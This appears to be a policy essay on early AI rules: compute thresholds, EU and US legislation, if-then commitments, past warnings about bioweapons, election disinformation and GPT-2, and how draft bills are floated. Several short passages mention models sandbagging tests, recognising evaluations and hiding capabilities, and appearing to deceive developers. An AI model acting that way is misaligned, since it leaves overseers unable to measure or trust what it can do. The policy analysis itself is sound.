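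In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that ranked among the best available. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that the final training run of R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million, so SB 1047's $100 million cut-off would have been more or less obsolete within months. They think legislators probably added the cut-off to reassure start-ups, and point out that changing it would have required a new bill. The compute threshold would also have missed R1. DeepSeek's published figures for model size and training data imply that training the base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the European threshold. Missing R1 would be a failure of the bill only if the model was dangerous enough to need the bill's safeguards, and strong reasoning at a low price doesn't prove that it was.

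Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Another option is to count inference itself. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference than with training, that one system can store results for another to use later, and that systems which keep learning blur the line between training and use. *Beyond Training* would keep thresholds for screening models at the training stage, but argues that they cannot govern what happens afterwards.

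### What became of the rules

The Biden order lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed a rule under it that would have made developers report their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though some asked for changes. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the department later abandoned the rule. By then, reasoning models had exposed a weakness in the threshold, but that was not why the order ended.

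European legislators had to revise their act while they were still negotiating it. Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* describes how the technology repeatedly changed after they had drafted rules for it. They began with rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring. When powerful general-purpose models arrived, they added the compute threshold and duties for developers to meet before release. Reasoning models and the practice of releasing many small updates then made those additions awkward too.

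Officials and outside experts dealt with some of this in a code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code contains much of the detail on safety frameworks and incident reports, and officials can update it without amending the Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the code's commitments are also meant to be interpreted by their purpose because AI changes so quickly.

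The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI before most of them had taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for some products. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU did this partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The rules were too early for the technology, in the sense used earlier, even though the EU had been working on them since 2021.

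The EU did not change its compute threshold, although it had made the threshold easy to change. Under Article 51 of the *AI Act*, the European Commission can amend the figure as technology develops, without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Tens of models were likely to pass the 2023 figure in the following months.

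In 2023 Anthropic voluntarily pledged to pause developing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one based on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition suggests that the pledge ended more because of competition than because of any flaw in how Anthropic measured danger.

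### Persistence or abandonment

So far, governments and companies have more often dropped or postponed early AI rules than kept bad ones for too long. The executive order and the pledge to pause are gone, and most of the high-risk duties have yet to begin. The European threshold is the best example of a rule that persisted, which happened because officials did not use their existing power to change it.

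The 10²⁶ figure also remained in use after the order that introduced it was gone. California's legislators used it in SB 1047 and SB 53, and Illinois used it in its audit law. Obernolte and Trahan (2026) used it again in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill for the US House, seventeen months after Trump revoked the order. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that some of the draft's disclosure provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word. A weak design can thus remain a template for later laws even when the original rule is gone. But the House draft repairs some of the weaknesses by counting reinforcement learning and other later training, and by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

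Some of this difference comes from the rules' legal form. NIH could loosen its recombinant DNA guidelines, and Trump could cancel the Biden order in a day, because neither was a statute. The EU had to pass a new law to postpone its high-risk rules. A rule that is easy to correct is also easy for an unfriendly successor to remove.

The record is too short to rule out lock-in. The oldest of these rules dates from 2023, and the Illinois auditors, who might defend a flawed law, have not started work. The simple model of when to go public assumed that a flawed law would permanently block a better one. A more realistic version would include the chance that the next government drops the law. That chance makes a bad early rule less harmful and a good one less valuable.

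### Rules designed to change

Of all AI rules, disclosure duties depend least on how a model works. A company can publish its safety tests whether its models improve through training or inference, and what it publishes helps legislators see where the technology is going. Leicht supports such duties but thinks they are bad politics on their own. If advocates call AI the biggest danger in history and then ask only for reports, a politician who might have led the campaign has no convincing solution to offer. He also doubts that any rule can ignore technical details and still deal with the largest risks.

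Companies can also comply without disclosing much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which met California's requirement with a brief, general account of its practices. California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the House draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these documents.

Winter and Bullock would also let an agency decide which models count as "frontier" models, because it can change a definition faster than a legislature can. They admit that agencies answer less directly to voters and that the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can give them. Small companies also lose the certainty of a fixed number. In practice, as in the European case, an agency with the power to update a threshold may leave it alone for years. Obernolte and Trahan gave the federal agency less freedom. Its director could only recommend new definitions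 to Congress, but would have to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete.

A sunset clause in the House draft would have ended its disclosure and audit rules, and its ban on state laws about developing AI models, after three years unless Congress renewed them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the sponsors hoped a three-year ban would be easier to accept than the ten-year one the Senate had rejected.

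Companies would have had up to a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors, so those duties might have applied for only two of the three years before they expired. The section establishing the federal testing centre had the same expiry date. Its director would have begun recommending better definitions by January 2028, and if Congress then failed to act, the centre would have lost its legal basis along with the rules it was supposed to improve. That is a serious possibility, since Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that Congress passed into law in 2023. Although a sunset clause makes legislators less likely to keep a bad rule through neglect, it also makes them more likely to lose a good one.

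### If-then rules

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y". For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer would have to prevent theft and misuse before releasing it. Karnofsky aims to prepare for serious risks without slowing models that do not pose them.

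A compute threshold is already a crude rule of this kind, with a trigger that is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Leicht's first objection is that a trigger based on capability, though more relevant, is much harder to measure. If legislators leave the decision to an expert panel, companies cannot predict when the rule will apply to them. If legislators name a specific test, developers can train their models to get the result they want, or have a model hide its ability by doing badly on purpose (sandbagging). Leicht did not think the leading tests of 2025 could prevent this.

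Leicht also objected that legislators want voters to see that they have dealt with a problem, but an if-then law may do nothing for years. He thought such laws suited low-profile subjects, where politicians care mainly about the outcome, and that AI was no longer one of them. Yet the delay also gives companies less reason to fight such a law, and it partly addresses Leicht's earlier complaint about early burdens by postponing most of them.

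Anthropic's pledge to pause was an if-then commitment, and the company changed it before it led to the long halt its supporters had imagined. This is stronger evidence against voluntary promises than against if-then laws, because a law would also bind competitors, at least those in the same country.

Leicht concluded that nobody knew enough to write comprehensive AI rules in 2025. He still opposed a moratorium on state laws because circumstances might change quickly. He favoured modest steps, such as disclosure and more technical staff in government. For anything larger, he wanted either a reliable way to tell which technical approach would last or a form of if-then rule that politicians would want to pass.

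### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their own strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now but prepare to impose them quickly and competently. This means requiring companies to share information, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping developers guard against theft and hiring many more experts. It is similar to quiet preparation, except that the government does the preparing, much of it in public.

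Their case depends on four assumptions: AI could transform society within ten years, nobody can predict how, governments will eventually have to oversee such a powerful technology, and building the ability to do that well takes years. If all four are true, they argue, governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation, and even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth taking.

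Winter and Bullock discuss the objections that officials with new powers might find reasons to use them too soon, and that a government might use them against its political opponents. They reply that most of their proposals give governments information rather than control, and that they deliberately left out broader emergency powers. They also argue that people who want strict rules immediately should still support these measures, because the measures are more likely to pass than an international ban on developing frontier AI.

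That chance may still be small. The reporting rule under the Biden order was almost exactly what Winter and Bullock recommend, and it did not survive a change of president. They also acknowledge that people in Washington treated a Senate bill on federal testing as a gesture with no serious prospect of passing. A government that accepted their assumptions might make nearly unlimited money available, but its political capital would still be limited.

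### Acting before deployment

Most early rules called for developers to test a model before releasing it. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that this is too late. Dangerous abilities may appear only after release, when users give a model new tools or train it further, and researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release. The article therefore recommends that governments define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development starts.

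This would prevent some harms that a test before release cannot, but it leaves regulators with a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma. They cannot test a model that does not exist, so they would have to rely on predictions, probably based partly on training compute. Those predictions will be less reliable the more a model's capabilities depend on inference compute rather than training compute.

Waiting for proof can also mean acting too late. Leicht considered two kinds of evidence that might tell governments when to act. The first is where companies put their chips, but this gives little indication of how they will use them, and nobody could have foreseen reasoning models from it. The second is effects on jobs or growth, which are easier to see but may appear only after the best time to act if AI capabilities jump suddenly. In 2024 Transformer described a proposal from a group of prominent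 researchers for a blueprint that would match policies in advance to possible findings, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm. Without something like this, critics can keep demanding more evidence by dismissing each new finding as too weak or too unlike the predicted disaster.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI companies should pause development now because models have met, or nearly met, conditions that someone might have set for a pause in 2020, such as a model appearing to deceive people or pretending to share its developers' aims. Nobody had agreed to these conditions in 2020, and it is easy to choose them in hindsight. Researchers may also have had good reasons to become less worried about some of them, but a written commitment would at least have forced them to state those reasons.

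Companies hold much of the relevant evidence, including results from their own safety tests and records of what went wrong. A government that wants to wait for better evidence could begin by requiring companies to report it. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have required this, and companies could have complied by sending a few emails a year.

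## Warnings that ran ahead of events and plans that went unused

Advocates used predictions to argue for most early AI rules, and several of those predictions are now old enough to check. If a predicted harm hasn't happened by the date the forecaster gave, it may still come later or it may never come, and at that point the two cases look the same. A false warning should still count against its author far more than one that was merely early.

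### Help with biological weapons

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that AI systems could already supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to cause biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. He warned of "a substantial risk" that, if progress continued, they would supply the rest within two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026), making many more people capable of a large-scale attack.

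Amodei's written warning applied only if nobody put suitable safeguards in place, a condition missing from the spoken version in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. He used the warning to argue for mandatory safety tests during training and before release, stronger security against theft, and more funding for research on measuring AI. He conceded that the tests might slow AI development substantially.

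Anthropic had studied AI's biological risks with biosecurity experts for six months, but outsiders could not check its evidence because it described the findings publicly only in general terms and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy made sense for this subject, but it left the public with weaker studies. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to gather worrying information about pathogens, but no comparison group used a search engine. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4 in a test of 100 biologists and students. All three studies tested planning or finding information, not laboratory work.

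Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it.

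Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so AI may have helped people get further without helping them finish. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

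So few people finished the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They overestimated how easy the work was, and probably how much AI would help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three AI companies belong, helped fund the trial, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

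The trial ended just after the second anniversary of Amodei's testimony, so it tested only the earliest date he gave. The models available that summer clearly did not give beginners everything they lacked. The trial did not test trained people, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the models of 2026.

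Meanwhile the developers had become more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though neither company claimed to have proof that its model could do this. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are companies' judgements of their own products, and Amodei had feared that a wider group than well-resourced attackers would gain the ability.

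His warning therefore looks early or unproven, not false. No large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but he had predicted that AI could enable one if safeguards were missing, not that one would happen. Companies have since added safeguards, so the absence of an attack is little evidence either way. The condition was reasonable, but sceptics can fairly complain that it makes the warning very hard to disprove.

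### AI disinformation in elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Later that month, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. But the disaster many people feared did not follow. The Cato Institute calls the effect of AI tools on the 2024 election "underwhelming" and says that AI disinformation did not become a direct problem in the 2026 midterms either. Cato gives no figures to support this. The Forum, for its part, was ranking risks, not predicting that any particular election would go wrong.

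Whether the warning was false or early depends on why so little happened. Precautions may have helped. US regulators declared AI voices in automated calls illegal within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and AI companies set up "war rooms" before the midterms. Cato thinks instead that voters are discerning and that misinformation mostly reaches people already inclined to believe it. If so, the warning was false, because elections never depended on convincing fakes being scarce. AI tools improved greatly between the two elections without an obvious increase in harm, which slightly favours Cato's explanation.

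### The delayed release of GPT-2

Enough time has passed to judge more firmly OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a distant predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails. OpenAI gave no date for these harms and said it was not sure it had made the right decision. It asked little of governments, mainly that they monitor the spread of AI and measure what it could do.

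According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), many language researchers said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The digital rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

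OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. When it released the third, it said that misuse could still change its plans for the fourth and largest. It released the fourth in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But readers rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, so there was little reason to keep withholding it.

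Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better systems and less serious effects than he had expected. Most people could not misuse the technology until somebody built an easy interface for it. The list had also left out filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which he considered probably the most disruptive use.

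Clark also suspects that withholding the model backfired. Other groups built and released similar systems, partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and he thinks fewer would have done so if OpenAI had published GPT-2. That would be backlash in the narrow sense, though researchers often copy new models anyway. A lasting restriction would have failed regardless, because the cost of training such a model fell, by Clark's rough estimate, from at least $50,000 to a few hundred dollars in five years.

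### What the warnings cost their authors

Politicians still listened to the people responsible for the GPT-2 episode. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's post. When he gave his biology warning four years later, senators of both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters, and one speaker at the hearing asked, "Will the Senate actually act?" Some senators may never have heard of GPT-2. If so, a poor reputation among researchers does not necessarily reach Congress, much as people in the tornado surveys knew little about forecasters' actual records.

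Legislators also kept biology in their bills after the weak results of early 2024, though any who felt misled by advocates could have dropped it. Seven months later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered biological weapons. SB 53 still counts expert-level help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk.

There is some evidence of lost credibility besides Leicht's report about the biology warnings. Cato uses the election warnings that didn't come true to argue against new rules, saying governments should leave misinformation to platforms, civil society and users. But Cato would probably have opposed new rules anyway.

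Clark's change of mind is more telling because he had helped issue the warning. By 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, pause AI development worldwide or create new bureaucracies, partly because he had learned from GPT-2 how badly he judged timing. He also thought governments rarely give back power. He had a stake in the licensing debate, since such a law would have covered his own company. Still, a failed warning can lead some of a movement's own members to lose confidence in the movement, and studies of hostile politicians would not detect this.

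The NBC exit poll found most voters gloomy about AI, but it cannot show which forecasters they trust. A better test would be to ask congressional staff which AI predictions they remember, who made them, and whether they would meet those people again.

### A British list from 2019

Effort can go to waste even if nobody makes a forecast. In 2019 a policy specialist applied principles from British nuclear safety to AI, mainly to find out whether policy work was a good fit. The notes ended with the hope that the ideas would be "at hand" if a serious event made the public demand regulation. The specialist published the notes in December 2022 under the name weeatquince, as *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)*, and added doubts beside many of the items.

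| Idea in 2019 | Author's view in 2022 | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Look further ahead for national risks | Still in favour | Partly used: the 2023 risk register treated AI as a long-term risk |
| Bring technical experts into government | Still in favour | Used: the AI Safety Institute hired them from 2023 |
| Fund outside safety research | Very cautious | Used: the institute makes grants |
| Record and share AI incidents | Nice to have | Used abroad: California, New York and the EU require reports |
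| Help protect AI companies from theft | Very cautious | Partly used: official security guidelines in 2023 |
| Officially recognise extreme risks | Unsure | Used: 28 countries did so at Bletchley in 2023 |
| Commission an independent expert review | Unsure | Used: Britain commissioned an international report in 2023 |
| Prepare defences against AI shocks | Too soon | Could still serve |
| Create an independent technology regulator | "Very very keen" | Unused, but could still serve |

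The author's doubts did not predict well what governments would want. Several ideas that looked unpromising in 2022 became policy within a year or two. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a single AI regulator. The doubts may still have been sound. The author worried that public research money would help companies build more powerful AI, and a government's decision to spend the money does not show that it won't.

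The list probably caused none of this, because it became public only two weeks after ChatGPT was released, and other people were proposing similar things. But it took very little to produce, and its author went on to work in policy advocacy.

### Green-Lowe's eleven orphaned proposals

The proposals that Green-Lowe catalogued in 2025 had better-known sponsors, including research institutes and law professors. The proposals' progress since then has been uneven.

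| Proposal | Missing in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share enormous AI profits | The clause itself | Could still serve, though OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in 2025 |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | A letter for an official to sign | Could still serve |
| Strict liability for AI harm | Text for each state | Partly used in a 2025 Senate bill on product liability |
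| Easier visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation | Politically blocked: new $100,000 fee for many skilled-worker visas |
| Compulsory insurance | The minimum cover | Could still serve |
| US grants for safety research | A budget and goals | Could still serve |
| International crisis hotline | Staffing and authority | Partly used in a planned US–China channel |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Costs and inspection plans | Partly used in a 2025 Senate bill on locating chips |
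| Ban or boycott of autonomous weapons | A treaty text and a list of targets | Could still serve |
| Company promises to follow NIST's standards | Checklists and pledges | Partly used: SB 53 makes developers explain how they use such standards |
| Researchers' access to models | Minimum terms | Partly used in the EU's code of practice |

The hotline has advanced furthest. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Green-Lowe had asked who would answer such a line, what authority they would have and how they would recognise a fake caller. The negotiators will have to answer the same questions, so anyone who had spent 2025 working out answers would now have something useful to offer.

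None of the eleven ideas is obsolete, but some of the details have aged. To show researchers how specific a proposal should be, Green-Lowe suggested annual reports on the location of every H100 and A100 chip, both of which Nvidia has since replaced with faster models. Another detail was doubtful from the start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, and Green-Lowe suspected that the figure came from an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets, not from any analysis of drones.

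Some proposals may have been rightly neglected. The commenter who defended the backlog judged only four of the eleven clearly good, and did not consider one of those four a priority. A full campaign for the other seven might have been more wasteful than leaving them alone.

### What survives an unused plan

Draft proposals last longest when they do not depend on one prediction. In 2019 OpenAI asked governments to measure AI capabilities, and five years later Clark still thought this was a good idea, though he had changed his mind about much else. The British and American institutes now do much of that work. Clark recommends advocating a few ideas that would be useful however AI develops. But officials also want names, numbers and deadlines, which go out of date first. An organisation can keep a bill's structure and revise the figures every year if someone funds the work.

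Skills and research methods also remain useful. Other laboratories can repeat the 2025 trial with newer models and track the same steps, whether or not Amodei's forecast proves right. A lobbyist who has learned to draft a bill can draft one on another subject. Contacts lose value sooner, because congressional staff change jobs and the members they work for lose elections.

In the simple model of when to go public, salvage affects the decision only if the public campaign alone produces it, because quiet preparation also produces drafts and trained people. Suppose a third of the campaign's extra cost pays for a list of supporters that the group can reuse, which lowers k from 0.03 to 0.02. With a 30% chance of a window, the break-even risk of discredit then rises from 0.53 to 0.61 in the first case and from zero to 0.14 in the second.

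A campaign cannot recover the money and time it spent, and political favours are also hard to regain. A senator who used up a year's goodwill on a bill about a danger that never arrived has less to offer the next campaign, even if that campaign's warning is better.

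## Closed briefings, leaks and discussion drafts

Advocates can find many of a proposal's faults before they ask a senator to risk any goodwill on it. They can explain it to a few staff members, send a draft to selected groups, leak it, publish an outline, or release the full text for comment. Each option brings in more critics than the one before and makes the idea harder to drop without embarrassment.

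### Staff briefings

In a staff briefing, an advocate explains an idea to one or two people who work for a legislator or an agency. Staff can speak frankly because nobody will quote them, and they know about practical obstacles, such as NIST's reluctance to enforce anything. But they can be friendly without committing to anything, so advocates can easily mistake politeness for support. The companies and state officials the rule would affect do not hear the briefing, so they cannot correct its mistakes.

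Some funders also pay for policy staff. On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small nonprofit, had placed them. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics suspected that the fellows were pushing Washington to focus on remote disasters and to adopt licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Horizon denied promoting particular policies. In December, Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped write parts of Biden's executive order on AI.

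None of this was strictly secret. Open Philanthropy listed its grants online, and scientific societies had paid for congressional fellows for decades. Few people in Washington had read the list, though, so the news looked like an exposure. The articles did not show that any fellow had shaped a rule to suit a company, but they gave opponents a way to attack AI safety proposals without discussing the contents. Advocates had to explain their funding when they wanted to explain their ideas. A fellow who discloses the source of their salary to every visitor would probably lose little influence and avoid most of that trouble.

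### Closed forums

A closed forum puts people who disagree in the same room without an audience. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December 2023. More than 60 senators attended the first, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, union leaders and civil rights advocates. One of the last two forums covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios".

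Schumer asked the guests at the first forum whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and reported that every one of them raised a hand. This was weaker evidence of agreement than it seemed, because nobody had to accept or reject a clause, and a union leader and a chief executive can both say yes while wanting opposite laws.

Members of both parties complained that the meeting was closed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had first proposed her consumer agency in a published article, thought the public should have been able to watch. Senator Josh Hawley called the meeting a "giant cocktail party" for the technology industry and stayed away. Many guests published written statements of their positions, but outsiders could not see what they conceded in discussion. The meeting was private mainly to allow such concessions.

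In May 2024 Schumer's group published a "roadmap" that called for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees. Civil society groups responded with a report accusing the senators of favouring industry. Congress passed no broad AI law that year. The forums may have taught some senators a good deal, but they also used up several months when public interest in AI was unusually high.

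### Drafts for selected readers

A sponsor learns much more from sending draft text to a few chosen groups than from discussing principles, because readers can say which words they would accept and what they want in return. But any reader can forward the draft. The sponsor also usually chooses friendly or powerful readers, and the people left out may later say that the chosen groups wrote the bill for themselves.

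Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal AI bill when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would have required the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside reviews. The government could have blocked a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would first have had to persuade a federal judge.

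The law firm reminded its clients that this was "an early, private draft", but critics judged it as the company's considered position. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. A company known for its safety warnings had more to lose from such a leak than one that had never asked for regulation.

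On 30 November Amodei published "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that it would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The outline was much stricter than the leaked draft. Criticism of the leak may have pushed the company toward stricter rules, but Amodei had already called for slower development in September, a month before the leak.

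### Leaks and trial balloons

A trial balloon is a proposal that officials leak or float without committing themselves, to see the reaction. Stephen Hess, a Brookings scholar who had worked in two White Houses, listed it as one of six kinds of leak in *The Government/Press Connection* (1984), alongside leaks to flatter the leaker, win favour with a reporter, advance a policy, settle a score or expose wrongdoing. He doubted that people who float a proposal usually want it to succeed, because supporters have too much invested to leave its fate to the press, and it is easier to stir up opposition to a plan than to build support for it. On this view, many trial balloons come from officials who want the proposal to fail.

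The law professor David Pozen explained in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) why governments put up with so many leaks. An official who plants a story wants to be able to deny it later. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would know that any unpunished leak was official. So officials tolerate some leaks they dislike in order to keep planted stories deniable. This makes it difficult for outsiders, and sometimes for other officials, to tell whether a leak is meant to test a proposal or sabotage it.

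Reactions to a trial balloon are also a biased sample of opinion. People who would lose from a plan respond within hours, while those who would gain often wait to see whether it is serious. A sponsor who counts the complaints will tend to underestimate support. The people least likely to be heard are those who have no press office and learn about the plan after news coverage has moved to other topics.

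In November 2025 a draft of President Trump's order against state AI laws leaked. Republican governors and others who had opposed the moratorium that summer objected again, and within days Reuters reported that the White House had put the order on hold. Trump signed it three weeks later, on 11 December. The final text dropped the criticism of SB 53 and said that the administration's proposed federal law should leave alone state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. It kept the task force to sue states, the list of onerous laws and the threat to broadband money. The leak seems to have changed details of the order but not its purpose, though nobody outside the White House can be sure which edits it caused. National Law Review reports that the Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026 but that the Commerce Department's review of state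 laws had stalled.

In a second case, in early May 2026, news reports said that the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials about hacking. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the rule to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. David Sacks, who had long opposed such rules, led the effort inside the administration to stop a planned order. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump pulled the order at the last minute in late May, three senior officials revived it, and he signed it on 2 June with voluntary testing.

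A month of publicity gave opponents time to remove the compulsory part, as Hess would have expected. It may also have made the voluntary version look moderate by comparison. Dean Ball called the signed order a mistake because it prepared the ground for licensing, and he criticised the administration for classifying the details of the voluntary system. He also called the order a fairly major win for officials who worried about safety. They got more than he had expected, even though they lost the clearance rule.

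### Outlines without text

An outline lets a sponsor take the lead on an issue and recruit allies before anyone can argue about wording. Scott Wiener did this in 2023 with SB 294, which drew little opposition. The White House used the same method in March 2026 with its four-page framework for overriding state AI laws, which, in National Law Review's reading, left the hardest questions about liability open.

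Supporters of an outline may each imagine a different bill. "Independent testing" could mean a yearly visit by a consultant or a permanent team with access to everything. Lawyers for small companies can't tell from a heading whether a rule would apply to their clients, and state attorneys general can't tell whether it would override one of their state's laws, so both groups are effectively excluded from the discussion. Opponents can also dismiss an outline as talk. Representative Greg Casar, who had sponsored a bill to ban superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's outline with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

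### The Great American AI Act draft

A discussion draft is legislative text that sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing it. Anyone can read it, but not everyone can afford a lawyer to write a reply. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules proposed by US agencies. They found that agencies changed their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. Members of Congress also need votes, so they may listen to different people than agencies do.

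The draft of the Great American AI Act came out of a long private negotiation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. On 4 June 2026 they and four colleagues, three members from each party in total, published the 269-page draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the two lead sponsors asked for feedback in a Bloomberg Law article the same day.

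Some opposition began before the draft text was ready. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state earlier that week, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson of Public First, called overriding the states a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft overrode more than it protected.

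Publishing the draft's exact wording made these objections more precise. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, neither of which has much to do with catastrophe. Transformer raised the concern that the clause might also override some child-safety laws without replacing them. It added that some senior Republicans already considered the clause too narrow, so Trahan could not give the critics everything they wanted.

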